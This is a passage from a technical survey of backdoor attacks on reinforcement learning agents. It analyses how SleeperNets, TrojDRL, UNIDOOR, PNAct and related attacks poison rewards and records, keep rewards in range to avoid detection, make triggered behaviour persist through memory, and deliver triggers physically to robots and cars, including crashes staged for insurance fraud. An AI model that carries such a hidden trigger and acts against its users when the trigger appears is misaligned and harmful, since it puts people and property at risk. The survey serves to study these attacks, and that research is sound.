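An invented task that lasts a single step, and does not come from their paper, shows what goes wrong without this condition. The agent sees an observation that occurs naturally and that the attacker also uses as the trigger. On natural visits, the correct action pays 1 and the target action pays 0. On poisoned visits, the attacker pays $c$ for the target action and $-c$ for the correct one. If a share $q$ of all visits is poisoned, the average rewards are

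$$\text{target action: } qc, \qquad \text{correct action: } (1-q) - qc.$$

The target action pays better when $qc > 1 - q - qc$, or

$$q > \frac{1}{2c+1}.$$

The attacker has to poison more than a third of the visits when $c = 1$, but just over one in eleven is enough when $c = 5$.

The agent receives the same observation on both kinds of visit, so it can't tell them apart. If $q$ is below the limit, the agent learns the correct action and the backdoor fails. If $q$ is above the limit, the agent also takes the target action when the observation occurs naturally, and loses the reward for the correct action each time. Disjointness guarantees that the observation never occurs naturally, so $q = 1$ and any positive $c$ is enough to teach the target action without reducing clean performance.

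The same example gives some meaning to Rathbun and colleagues' remark that an attack can still succeed when triggered states are "sufficiently rare" in the clean task. Suppose that the attacker inserts the pattern into a share $\beta$ of all observations and that it also turns up by itself in a share $n$. Then $q = \beta/(\beta + n)$, and the condition above becomes

$$n < 2c\beta.$$

With $c = 1$, the pattern may occur naturally up to twice as often as the attacker inserts it. In a training run like Kiourti and colleagues', with 20,000 poisoned states out of 80 million, that would allow nearly 40,000 natural occurrences. The backdoored agent would act wrongly in all of them, but they would make up only 0.05% of the run. An attacker can therefore get a backdoor that works and is hard to notice even if the trigger sometimes occurs naturally.

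The numbers are less favourable when mistakes are expensive. If the correct action is worth $G$ more than the target action on natural visits, the limit rises to

$$q > \frac{G}{G + 2c}.$$

For $G = 10$ and $c = 1$, the attacker has to poison more than 83% of the visits. Attackers tend to want target actions with a large $G$, and Rathbun and colleagues chose their target actions for the damage they could do. A larger $c$ compensates for a large $G$, but a victim who monitors training may notice unusually large rewards, so Kiourti and colleagues' attacker keeps all rewards within the normal range.

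These limits are rough because $G$ also includes later rewards in tasks with many steps, and a neural network may confuse similar observations. Rathbun and colleagues meant all six of their test triggers to be out of distribution, so their experiments don't test the relaxed condition.

In the proof, two lemmas would contradict each other if a state could be both clean and triggered. In clean states, a policy's value in the poisoned task must equal its value in the original task. In triggered states, it must equal the probability that the policy takes the target action. Suppose the state where the LavaWorld robot faces lava were in both sets, and the target action were to move forward. A policy that always moves forward there would need a value of 0, because the robot earns nothing in the original task, and also 1, because it always takes the target action.

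*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) makes the related assumption that the trigger may change a state only in directions that normal states hardly use. If normal states were points scattered across a tabletop, the trigger would lift a point off the table. The paper considers agents that share their policies with each other. Several malicious agents each hide part of the backdoor in their own policy, and an honest agent that averages the shared policies unknowingly assembles the whole backdoor.

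Normal states may still vary a little in those directions, since Gao and colleagues only require the variation to stay below a fixed bound. Their backdoor policy matches an optimal policy on the support of the normal states and can differ from it only outside that support. They define normal states as those an optimal policy visits, so the environment may easily produce a state outside that support.

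Not every formal treatment separates triggered from clean states. *UNIDOOR* (2025), a general framework for attacks that teach particular actions, defines the triggered states as a subset of the task's state space. The notation alone doesn't show whether that space contains only what the clean environment can produce, which would contradict Rathbun and colleagues' condition, or every valid input, which would be compatible with it.

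### The triggers behind the SleeperNets results

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets in six environments with three kinds of trigger:

| Environment | What the agent reads | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, Q*bert, Car Racing and Highway Merge | Four stacked greyscale images of 86 by 86 pixels | A 6-by-6 checkerboard at the top of every image in the stack |
| Safety Car, a wheeled robot | Its own motion and 16 LiDAR readings for objects called vases | Four of the vase readings set to 1, as if vases stood in front, behind, left and right |
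| Trade BTC, simulated bitcoin trading | Daily prices and trading volume | An extra input that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise |

The checkerboard derives directly from the Atari patch. It covers 36 of 7,396 pixels, or about half a percent of each image. Kiourti and colleagues marked only the last frame, whereas Rathbun and colleagues mark all four. Unlike Gu and colleagues with the dark corner, Rathbun and colleagues don't describe checking that the pattern never appears in the games, though it is very unlikely to appear by accident.

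The Safety Car trigger, four vases around the robot, is impossible because the task has only one vase. With three more vases, that arrangement could become a reachable observation.

Unlike the other triggers, the bitcoin trigger is an input that the clean task doesn't have, so an agent trained on the ordinary data would have one network input too few to accept it. Rathbun and colleagues added the input mainly to make the trigger "truly out of distribution" without damaging the market data. If they had changed a price instead, one could argue that the target action, betting everything on a fall in bitcoin, was the right response to that price. They say this would make the attack more like an adversarial example than a backdoor. Their reasoning is close to Kiourti and colleagues' requirement that a normal agent ignore the patch.

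The extra input solves the measurement problem but makes the attack harder to imagine in practice. The victim would have to deploy an agent with an unexplained input that is always 0, and the attacker would need some way to set it to 1.

With these triggers, the experiments also follow the proof only loosely. The proof assumes that every triggered state comes from exactly one clean state, so the trigger is in principle reversible. But setting four LiDAR readings to 1 erases their original values, so two clean observations that differ only in those readings become identical. Rathbun and colleagues say that this assumption does not hinder the attack in practice, and SleeperNets reached a 100% attack success rate in all six environments.

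### What a proof under disjointness covers

Rathbun and colleagues begin with systems where a backdoor would be dangerous, such as warehouse robots and self-driving vehicles. Their theorems give a strong result about what an attacker with access to training can teach an agent. If the attacker can enforce the poisoned task, and the learning algorithm finds an optimal policy for it, the agent will take the target action in every triggered state and behave optimally in every clean one.

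The backdoor may still never activate in use. In the poisoned task, the attacker puts the agent into a triggered state with probability $\beta$ at each step. In the original task nobody does this, and under disjointness no sequence of actions leads from a clean state to a triggered one. If the deployed environment matches the original task and nobody interferes, the agent will never enter a triggered state. A claim that the backdoor is dangerous in deployment therefore needs an additional premise, that somebody can make the deployed agent observe the trigger.

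Disjointness doesn't make this premise false either. The set $S$ describes the victim's task, often a simulator, and the world contains things the simulator leaves out. An attacker could put three more vases around a robot whose designers planned for one, or lay a printed patch on its floor. Either trigger would be out of distribution for the training environment, but the attacker could still deliver it.

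Even then, the theorems would apply only if the agent received exactly the observation that the trigger function produces. A patch on the floor may appear at an unfamiliar angle or in poor light, and the attacker doesn't control the LiDAR readings that come with it. The resulting observation may be in neither $S$ nor $S_p$. The poisoned task contains only those two sets of states, so the proof doesn't cover how the agent responds to such an observation, which depends on how the network generalises.

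## Why do most of these attacks teach the agent a single action?

Most of the attacks described so far train the agent to take one target action whenever it observes the trigger. For SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues write this aim as

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi^{bd}(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\big],$$

where $a^+$ is the target action, $\delta(s)$ is a clean state with the trigger added, and $\pi^{bd}$ is the backdoored policy. The formula contains no term for what happens afterwards. If the target action is "turn right", the attacker wants a car to turn right on a right-hand bend, on a left-hand bend and next to a wall.

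Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, call teaching the agent a single action the current standard aim. They reason that it gives the attacker control, because the attacker can predict what the agent will do in any state.

A single action is also simple to learn, because the same action is correct in every triggered state and the agent needs no plan or memory. *UNIDOOR* argues that the backdoor is so much simpler than the task that it could dominate early training, so its attack waits until the agent has made some progress. Its results don't support this concern. Without the delay, clean performance stayed the same or rose in all three groups of tasks, while the attack success rate in the multi-agent group fell from 53% to 17%.

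### Taking the future out of the reward

An action can be simple to learn and still give the agent a lower return than the alternatives. Suppose the target action ends a game, any other action leads to a state with a value of 50, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the attacker sets the reward to +1 for the target action and −1 for any other, the target action has a value of 1 and the alternatives have a value of $-1 + 0.99 \times 50 = 48.5$, so the agent will avoid the target action.

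SleeperNets removes the future from this comparison. When the agent takes action $a$ in a triggered state $s_p$ and arrives in $s'$, the attacker sets the reward to

$$R'(s_p, a, s') = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s').$$

The first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The second subtracts the discounted value of the next state. The value of $s_p$ includes that same discounted value with a plus sign, so the two cancel:

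$$V(s_p) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_p)\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s') + \gamma V(s')\big] = \pi(a^+ \mid s_p).$$

The value of a triggered state equals the probability that the policy takes the target action there (Lemma 1 of the SleeperNets paper). In the example, the target action is still worth 1, but the alternative is now worth $0 - 49.5 + 49.5 = 0$. A policy that takes the target action 93% of the time therefore has a value of 0.93 there, and can raise it only by taking that action more often.

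The attacker also adjusts the reward on the step before the trigger appears, so the agent's expected return is the same as if the trigger had not appeared. Given that no state is both clean and triggered, the backdoor then gives the agent no reason to change its clean behaviour.

The attacker doesn't know $V$ in practice. Once an episode has finished, SleeperNets estimates a state's value from the rewards the agent collected after that state. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of this estimate the attack subtracts. In the simulated game Car Racing, the attack success rate was 22–23% with nothing subtracted and 97–100% with the full amount subtracted. In Breakout and Safety Car it was 100% either way, so the subtraction matters only in some tasks.

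TrojDRL and several later attacks use fixed rewards of $+c$ and $-c$ instead. Rathbun and colleagues prove that these can fail however large $c$ is. In one of their two counterexamples, taking the target action at the start ends the episode, while the other action leads to a state called Survive, where the agent can keep taking the target action forever. If the trigger is always present, an agent that starts with the other action loses $c$ once and then earns $c$ at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is worth $-c + 9c = 8c$, compared with $c$ for starting with the target action. Increasing $c$ scales both values equally, so the agent still starts with the other action.

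This calculation counts every later state as triggered, which is far above a real poisoning rate. If only 0.5% of later states carried the trigger and survival earned no other reward, refusing would give a higher return only for $\gamma$ above about 0.9975. But ordinary rewards can also make survival worthwhile, as in the game worth 50. A fixed reward would work in that game if $c$ exceeded 24.75.

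However, large fixed rewards can damage clean performance. In Car Racing, increasing $c$ from 5 to 10 raised TrojDRL's attack success rate from 18% to 73%, but cut the agent's clean return from 96% to 27% of normal. The other counterexample suggests that this can happen when an agent chooses a slower route because it offers more chances to collect $c$.

### Success rates from 2019 to 2024

The fixed rewards worked very well at first. In 2019 Kiourti and colleagues attacked agents in six Atari games. When the trigger was present, the agents with a target action chose it 99–100% of the time, while normal agents almost always spread their choices over several actions. Poisoning 20,000 states could be enough to teach a target action, but teaching an agent to act at random when it saw the trigger took more. In Crazy Climber, for example, the researchers poisoned 80,000.

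Five years later, Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with a version of TrojDRL that leaves the agent's actions alone during training. SleeperNets reached 100% in every environment, while TrojDRL reached 99.8% in Breakout but only 57.2% in Highway Merge, a simple driving task. Each figure is the average of three training runs at the best of several settings. TrojDRL's runs in Highway Merge varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

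The two environments differ in how much harm a wrong action does. In Highway Merge, the car is supposed to merge left, and the target action is to merge right, which can cause a collision. In Breakout, a player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. Rathbun and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is why Breakout was by far the easiest of their environments to poison. The early Atari results are therefore weak evidence about tasks where the target action does immediate damage.

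### What a high success rate doesn't measure

Rathbun and colleagues measure SleeperNets' success by adding the trigger to observations from a recorded clean episode, so the agent never carries out the actions it chooses when it sees the trigger. In a racing task, for example, the car in these observations is mostly where a competent driver would have put it. A car that has turned right ten times in a row may be on the grass, facing backwards, and the 100% success rate doesn't measure what the policy does there.

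The measure also doesn't include how much harm the attack does. In the bitcoin task, SleeperNets gave the agent a 100% probability of betting everything on a fall in the price when the trigger appeared. Rathbun and colleagues note that the agent can correct the mistake the next day, so it risks only one day's change in price. If bitcoin rose by 3% that day, the agent would lose roughly 3% of the portfolio.

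Kiourti and colleagues measure harm more directly with time to failure, the number of consecutive states that must contain the trigger before the player loses a life. In Breakout, the agent backdoored by their strong attack lasted 24 states on average, compared with 723 for the normal agent.

The attacker therefore had to show the trigger about 24 times in a row. If the trigger appeared only once, the agent would make one wrong move, then act normally at the next clean observation. About 20 states pass between hits of the ball, so the paddle would usually have time to move back. A single appearance might still make the agent lose a life if the ball were about to arrive, but time to failure doesn't measure how often this would happen.

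*UNIDOOR* reports similar tests on six control tasks, again with the trigger held on. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and it normally did so for 495 steps. When the backdoor made it push constantly in one direction, the pole fell after about 10. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. An agent that only accelerated to the right failed to reach the top within 10,000 steps, while random actions got there in 7,291 on average. Repeating one action can therefore be worse than acting at random, but these figures also apply only when the attacker controls the agent's observations throughout.

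A single-action backdoor is thus easier to train, but the attacker has more to do at deployment. They have to either keep the trigger in the agent's observations or make it appear at the one moment when the target action is disastrous. The second option requires knowing what the agent is doing at the time.

### Rewards within the natural range

The attacks up to 2024 also depended on rewards that a careful victim might notice or remove. In 2025, Rathbun and colleagues found that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards ranging from −5 to +6 in the Atari game Q\*bert, where natural rewards lie between 0 and 1. Many training programs clip or rescale rewards, which can erase such values. A victim who knows the natural range could also flag every reward outside it, with no false alarms.

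What counts as natural depends partly on the definition. Kiourti and colleagues worked with rewards between −1 and 1 and considered their changes to be within the normal range. Under the 2025 definition, their penalty of −1 would be too low for an Atari game.

The 2025 paper uses a small example to show why limits on rewards matter. One action leads to a state called Prosper, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the target action ends the episode with no reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching Prosper is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 99$. If rewards can't exceed 1, the attacker can offer at most 1 for the target action. Forcing the agent to take the target action during training doesn't help either, because it gives the agent more experience of the action without raising the action's value.

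Rathbun and colleagues solve this with adversarial inception, which falsifies the agent's record of what it did. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps at which the agent made a good choice, adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. Suppose a car drove straight on and stayed on the road. In the altered record, the car saw the trigger, turned right and stayed on the road. The agent learns that turning right is safe when the trigger is present, and at deployment it drives off the road. In the small example, the target action is now worth $1 + 99 = 100$, because it appears to lead to Prosper and also earns the largest permitted reward.

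Four environments appear in both the 2024 and the 2025 experiments. The table gives the attack success rate in each, using the higher of the two poisoning rates that the researchers tried in 2025.

| | SleeperNets, unlimited rewards (2024) | TrojDRL, unlimited rewards (2024) | SleeperNets, limited rewards (2025) | TrojDRL, limited rewards (2025) | Inception, limited rewards (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
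| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 100% |
| Q\*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 100% |
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 61.6% |

The two sets of experiments differ in other ways too. The target action in Breakout changed from "move right" to "do nothing", and in Safety Car the attackers poisoned less in 2025 than in 2024. But in Highway Merge they poisoned 10% of the training steps, up from 0.5%, so less poisoning can't explain the collapse of the older attacks there.

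Highway Merge gives only positive rewards, so an attacker who stays within the limits can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. A crash also ends the episode, so the agent receives no further rewards. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that designers might build tasks this way to make backdoors harder to plant.

Under limited rewards, the older attacks worked best where one wrong action does little harm. Inception weakens that pattern because it reached 100% in the Atari game Frogger, where one move down at the wrong time can end the attempt, while SleeperNets got 0% there at the same poisoning rate. Inception requires more access to training, however, since it changes recorded actions as well as observations and rewards. The Daze attack of 2026, by contrast, doesn't change rewards at all.

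### Several triggers, each with its own action

*UNIDOOR* lets the attacker plant several backdoors, each linking one trigger to one target action. It contrasts these action-level backdoors with policy-level ones, where a trigger switches the agent to a different long-term aim. If a policy-level backdoor sends a car to a hospital, the attacker would have to retrain the agent to send the car to a supermarket instead. With a separate trigger for each action, the attacker could steer the car to either place by showing the right triggers in the right order.

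This flexibility requires the attacker to closely control the car's observations for the whole journey. *UNIDOOR* assumes an attacker who can alter those observations, but its tests of harm only keep one trigger active until the agent fails, which is much easier than steering the car.

*UNIDOOR* plants backdoors by adjusting its reward during training. It raises the reward when the agent is slow to learn the target action and lowers it when clean performance suffers. With one backdoor per agent, its success rate averaged 85% across 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm, compared with 58% for TrojDRL, which uses fixed rewards. With several backdoors in the same agent, *UNIDOOR*'s average fell to 68%. Success stayed at 98% in CartPole, but in WorldCom, a multi-agent task, it fell from 98% to 5% under one of the algorithms. *UNIDOOR* attributes the general decline to agents having to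 learn more trigger-action pairs from the same amount of poisoning.

Continuous controls make even a single action harder to teach. An agent that can set a motor to any speed will rarely try the attacker's exact speed by chance, so the reward rarely reinforces it. *UNIDOOR* therefore writes the target action, with a little random noise, into some of the training records. Without this step, its success rate on simulated robots fell from 89% to 42%.

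### Reaching the goal unsafely

Other attacks change how the agent behaves over a whole episode. Examples include the goal-changing backdoors in LavaWorld and Modified Safety Gymnasium, and *BACKDOORL*, where an opponent's moves make the agent fail. *PNAct* (2025) keeps the agent's goal but changes how much danger it accepts while pursuing it.

The attack is on safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a cost as well as a reward and must maximize its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit, here 25. In the experiments, simulated robots have to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The backdoored robot avoids the hazards in normal episodes, but when five vases stand in a set arrangement, it heads for the goal and does much less to avoid the hazards.

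The attacker first trains two ordinary policies, one that considers only reward and one that also respects the cost limit. The backdoored policy then learns from both. In normal states it moves towards the safe policy's actions and away from the reckless policy's, and in triggered states it does the reverse. With $a^+$ now standing for the action to imitate and $a^-$ for the action to avoid, the main part of the training loss is

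$$\lambda\, J\big(\pi(s), a^+\big) - (1-\lambda)\, J\big(\pi(s), a^-\big),$$

where $J$ measures the distance between two actions and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Unlike a target action, $a^+$ depends on the state.

In one typical case, with a simple robot and the trigger in roughly one training episode in ten, the average cost rose from 22.6 without the trigger to 45.9 with it. The average reward also rose, from 15.9 to 21.7, so someone who watched only the reward would think the robot was doing better. The arrangement of vases alone doesn't explain the higher cost, because a safe agent of the same type without the backdoor had an average cost of 26.2 in normal episodes and 26.3 with the arrangement.

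The overall results are less convincing. Of 45 combinations of robot, safe algorithm and poisoning frequency, 40 met the paper's criteria for an effective and stealthy backdoor. But the criteria use only averages. One of the 40 had an average cost of 24.99 without the trigger and 25.78 with it, and passed because the limit lies between the two. The cost of individual episodes varied by around 30 in either direction, so the difference could easily be chance.

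*PNAct* measures harm over complete episodes, which SleeperNets' success rate does not. It also shows that a longer-lasting behaviour doesn't always need a network with memory, although *UNIDOOR* lists memory as a requirement of policy-level backdoors. The policy in *PNAct* chooses each action using only the current state. It can behave recklessly for a whole episode because the vases, and therefore the trigger, are present throughout.

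### A backdoor that outlasts its trigger

An agent with memory can continue the triggered behaviour after the trigger disappears. *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this at about the same time as TrojDRL, and each paper claims to be the first on backdoors in reinforcement learning agents. The agent crosses a grid with holes and sees only the squares directly around itself. The user wants it to go to the top right corner, and the attacker wants it to go to the top left. In one example, a coloured patch appears in the agent's observation at step 12 and is gone at step 13, but the agent still goes to the top left. In the same grid without the patch, it goes to the top right.

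The agent's network is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which carries a set of numbers called the cell state from one step to the next. At each step it calculates

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the cell state, $\tilde{c}_t$ is new information from the current step, and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much old information the network keeps and how much new information it adds. If the trigger sets one entry of the cell state to 1 and the forget gate for that entry stays at 0.99, about 0.61 is left after 50 steps. At 0.9, only 0.005 would be left. Training can therefore turn part of the cell state into a lasting record that the trigger has appeared.

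Yang and colleagues treat this record as a hidden part of the environment's state, and train one network to earn the user's reward before the trigger and the attacker's reward after it. They add that another trigger could switch the agent back to normal, and that the agent could wait until some critical decision before changing its behaviour. Either extension would make it harder for an investigator to trace the behaviour to its cause.

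This attack has a large advantage over a single-action backdoor because one altered observation redirects the rest of the journey, whereas the Breakout attacker had to insert the patch about 24 times in a row. But the network can forget one policy while it learns the other, and Yang and colleagues warn that unintended patterns may also switch on the hidden policy. In an agent without memory, an accidental match may cause only one wrong action that nobody notices, but it could send their agent, which has memory, to the wrong corner of the grid while the user is still testing it.

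## Could an attacker put such a trigger in front of a real sensor?

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the trigger into the agent's input with a line of code. Outside a simulator, an observation starts as light or a reflected laser pulse and goes through several stages before it reaches the network. An attacker can interfere at any stage, but each requires a different kind of access.

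### From the scene to the network

The TurtleBot3 Burger, the small wheeled robot that Huang and colleagues attacked, processes its sensor data in a typical sequence of stages. Its camera takes colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, 22 to 24 times a second. Software shrinks each image to 84 by 84 pixels and rescales its brightness values to between 0 and 1. The LiDAR takes a scan of 360 distances about seven times a second, and the software keeps 36 distances from each scan. The software then pairs each image with a scan taken within 0.15 seconds of it, or with the latest scan available, and passes both to the network. Many Atari agents add a stage called frame stacking, which joins the last few images so that the input contains information about movement.

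| Where the attacker interferes | Example | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | A printed patch on the floor | Being near the robot, or controlling something near it |
| The sensor | A speck stuck to the lens | Touching the robot |
| The data before preprocessing | A pattern drawn into the full-size image | Running code on the robot, or altering data on its way to the software |
| The finished input | Every number in the observation rescaled | Running code immediately before the network |

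The last two rows are interception attacks. *PNAct* lets its attacker either alter the model's input or modify the environment, but these options place very different demands on the attacker.

Kiourti and colleagues' corner patch belongs in the last row. An Atari agent receives its picture from the game program in software, not through a camera, so an attacker has to alter either the program or the data. If the agent did watch a monitor through a camera, a sticky dot left on the screen would appear in all of the stacked frames after a few steps, whereas the researchers' formula puts the patch only in the newest one. The agent may never have received an input with the patch in every frame during training.

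A rescaled state vector is even harder to produce physically. In LavaWorld, no arrangement of squares changes the code for lava from 9 to 109. For all of a real robot's LiDAR readings to grow by 50%, every wall would have to be 50% farther away. The walls would also have to move as the robot drove, because if it approached a wall at 0.2 metres per second, the reading would have to shrink at 0.3 metres per second. An attacker with access to the software could multiply the numbers directly.

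### What a camera does to a pattern

The camera and the software change a physical pattern before it reaches the network. On the TurtleBot3, one pixel of the network's image covers about 7.6 by 5.7 camera pixels. If the software averages over that area, a square with a brightness of 200 on a black background produces nine pixels with the value 200 when it lines up with a 3-by-3 block of the network's image. If the square is off by half a pixel in both directions, it spreads over 16 pixels, of which four have the value 200, eight have 100 and four have 50. A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide is degraded more, because a sideways shift of half a pixel turns it uniformly grey.

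The robot's low viewpoint also makes the near edge of a square on the floor look wider than the far edge. As the robot approaches, the square grows, slides down the image and disappears off the bottom. Squeezing a 640-by-480 image into a square makes everything a quarter narrower relative to its height. Dim light might turn a pixel value of 200 into 140.

Sensor noise probably matters less for a large patch. Each pixel in the downsampled image averages about 44 camera pixels, which makes independent noise six to seven times weaker.

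The backdoor may still work. Ashcraft and colleagues' agents often reacted to patterns that only resembled the trigger, which would help an attacker whose printed pattern looks slightly different each time.

### Unusual objects are easy to place

Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) say that out-of-distribution triggers have to be inserted after the sensor digitises a signal and before the signal reaches the network. They conclude that in-distribution triggers are easier to activate and more dangerous. The first claim is true of their own LavaWorld trigger, but not of out-of-distribution triggers in general.

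An attacker can put some out-of-distribution triggers in front of a real sensor. Vyas and colleagues use a sticker on a stop sign as their example of a completely out-of-distribution item, but anybody with a sticker can put one there, as Gu and colleagues did with a Post-it note. The sensor digitises the sticker along with the rest of the sign. A trigger is out of distribution if the environment would not produce it without the attacker, but the attacker may still be able to add or arrange it.

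The following table assumes an attacker who can act in public like anybody else but has no access to the agent's software.

| | Deliverable | Not deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| **In distribution** | The car in front slows to a particular speed at a particular distance | A particular run of daily bitcoin prices |
| **Out of distribution** | A printed patch on the floor in front of a robot | A LavaWorld observation with every number rescaled |

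Which of these triggers an attacker could deliver depends on their access and money. An attacker who can log in to the robot's computer can feed the rescaled observation to the policy, and one with enough money might be able to create the run of prices, at least for a small cryptocurrency.

Other ways of sorting triggers can hide this difference. *Plan2Cleanse* separates attacks set off by an opponent's actions from those that perturb observations, for example with a patch. This puts a patch on the floor in the same category as a patch written into a game's pixels, even though an attacker could print the first but would have to break into the system to insert the second.

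In-distribution triggers can also be hard to deliver. Ashcraft and colleagues say that the two blocks that move with their robot in Modified Safety Gymnasium affect its LiDAR readings in much the same way as interception would. A real attacker would need two moving objects that could keep pace with the robot. Ashcraft and colleagues are more cautious in their section on future work than in their introduction, and call for experiments on whether in-distribution triggers really are the greater risk.

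### A printed patch in front of a real robot

Huang and colleagues tested an out-of-distribution trigger, a printed patch, on a physical TurtleBot3 robot. The robot's observation includes a camera image and 36 LiDAR distances, and the patch changes only the image.

Huang and colleagues call the LiDAR readings uncontrollable. This is reasonable for a sheet of paper, which lies too low for the scanner to detect. The same patch then appears with different LiDAR readings each time, and the backdoor has to work with all of them. An attacker could, however, change the readings with a box.

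Their attack, the diffusion-guided backdoor attack or DGBA, starts from a policy trained normally in a simulator. Each round of further training has five steps:

1. The robot collects 2,048 steps of experience, and the attacker picks the 5% with the largest advantages, positive or negative. These are the steps that influence learning most.
2. For each of these images, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures in small steps, generates a patch of 16 by 16 pixels.
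3. The software varies the patch's appearance and pastes it into the lower part of the image.
4. The policy trains towards a target command on these images, after ordinary training on the clean ones.
5. With the policy held fixed, the diffusion model trains to make patches that bring the robot's command closer to the target.

The target is a forward speed $v_{\text{des}}$ and a turning speed $w_{\text{des}}$. The loss measures how far the robot's command $(v, w)$ is from it:

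$$\ell = \frac{(v - v_{\text{des}})^2}{v_{\max}^2} + \frac{(w - w_{\text{des}})^2}{w_{\max}^2}.$$

The experiments used four target actions: stop, drive straight ahead, turn left and turn right. For deployment, the attacker generates one patch, prints it and puts it on the robot's route. The patch varies only during training, which teaches the policy to react to a whole family of patches.

The table gives results on the real robot for two learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. The clean figure is the share of patch-free trials in which the robot reached its goal without colliding. The attack figure is the share in which it carried out the target behaviour after the patch came into view.

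| | PPO, clean | PPO, attack | TRPO, clean | TRPO, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 91.1% | not reported | 93.4% | not reported |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets reached 100% in all six of its original simulated environments, so its 21.3% and 11.9% are a large drop, even though the tasks differ. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, because DGBA trains the policy directly towards the target command, whereas TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed to work by changing rewards.

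Huang and colleagues also tested DGBA with PPO, removing one part of the attack at a time. Replacing the diffusion model with a single fixed patch lowered the attack success rate to 43.4%, below BadRL's. The rate was 56.7% without the variations in appearance, and 51.6% when the training steps to poison were chosen at random. Poisoning 15% of the steps instead of 5% raised the attack success rate to 89.4% but lowered clean performance to 81.6%.

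The paper's explanation is that random patches make the attack less sensitive to changing LiDAR readings. The fixed-patch test doesn't isolate this effect, because removing the diffusion model removes both the randomness and the tuning of the patch. The mathematical argument also has a gap. Averaging over random patches makes the loss vary less with the LiDAR readings than it would for a typical patch from the same generator, but the loss for one particular fixed patch could vary even less.

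It is also unclear how well the training imitated a robot approaching a real patch. The main text lists changes of perspective, rotation and colour among the variations, but the appendix gives settings only for brightness, contrast, partial covering and scale. The scale change resizes the patch and then returns it to 16 by 16 pixels, which would alter its sharpness but not how much of the image it covers. The patch is also always in the same place in the training images, while a real patch moves down the image as the robot approaches.

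The paper doesn't give the number of trials, so we can't tell how precise its success rates are. With 20 trials per attack, a rate near 57% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 for 200 trials.

It also doesn't report how often a robot without the backdoor did the same thing when it saw the patch. This matters most for driving straight ahead, because the task rewards speed and penalises turning, so an ordinary robot would often drive straight over a piece of paper.

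The robot could turn the patch out of its camera's view in less than a second, because the target speed for turns is 1.8 radians (about 103 degrees) per second. The policy has no memory, so it would then go back to normal driving. Driving straight into an obstacle is more promising for an attacker, who can put the patch in front of one. Huang and colleagues show a run that ended in a collision.

All the physical tests used one model of robot indoors among static obstacles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other robots and sensors still need testing.

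### Other tests on real robots

Rathbun and colleagues tested the Daze attack, also from 2026, by moving backdoored agents from simulation to robots with real depth cameras. They used two tasks, Intersection and Waiter, and built the simulated versions to be nearly identical to the real ones. To their knowledge, this is the first demonstration of a reinforcement learning backdoor causing harmful behaviour in real robots, though Huang and colleagues' work dates from about the same time.

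The hardware results are mainly photographs and videos, plus the speeds recorded in two runs of Intersection, one with the trigger and one without. They show that the behaviour can carry over to a real robot, but two runs are too few to show how reliably it does. A depth camera also limits the choice of trigger because it measures distance instead of colour. A flat printed patch would barely register, so an attacker would need an object with a noticeable shape.

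*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) used ordinary workshop objects as triggers. In one task, the arm clears a table and sorts the items onto a tray by colour. When the trigger object is present, the arm drops a reel of blue solder wire while lifting it. The attackers modified only five training episodes, or 10% of the total. On one of the two arms, an xArm 6, the attack succeeded in up to ten out of ten trials. This is a good result for a physical attack, but an attack with a true success rate of 75% would still succeed in all ten trials about 6% of the time.

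The arms' policy turns camera images into movements. The policy probably learned from demonstrations, since 50 episodes are very few for trial and error. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a trigger can work through a camera than about reinforcement learning.

### A driver as the trigger

An attacker can create a trigger without adding a patch or object by controlling something the agent already observes. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, a self-driving car shares a 230-metre circular road with cars that behave like human drivers. The self-driving car observes its own speed and position and those of the car in front. The attacker supplies the backdoored controller and drives the car in front.

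Without the self-driving car, stop-and-go waves form on the road. The car's normal controller removes them in about 50 seconds. Wang and colleagues planted the backdoor by retraining this controller on 80,000 genuine observations paired with its usual actions and 800 trigger observations paired with harmful actions.

In an "insurance attack", the attacker wants the self-driving car to hit the attacker's car from behind, because in many countries the driver behind is at fault. In one run, the attacker slowed to about 2.2 m/s for one second. The self-driving car was then 2.17 metres behind, travelling at 3.99 m/s. The normal controller would have braked hard, at 2.98 m/s², but the backdoored one accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and crashed within a second. The attack succeeded from all 20 random starting conditions.

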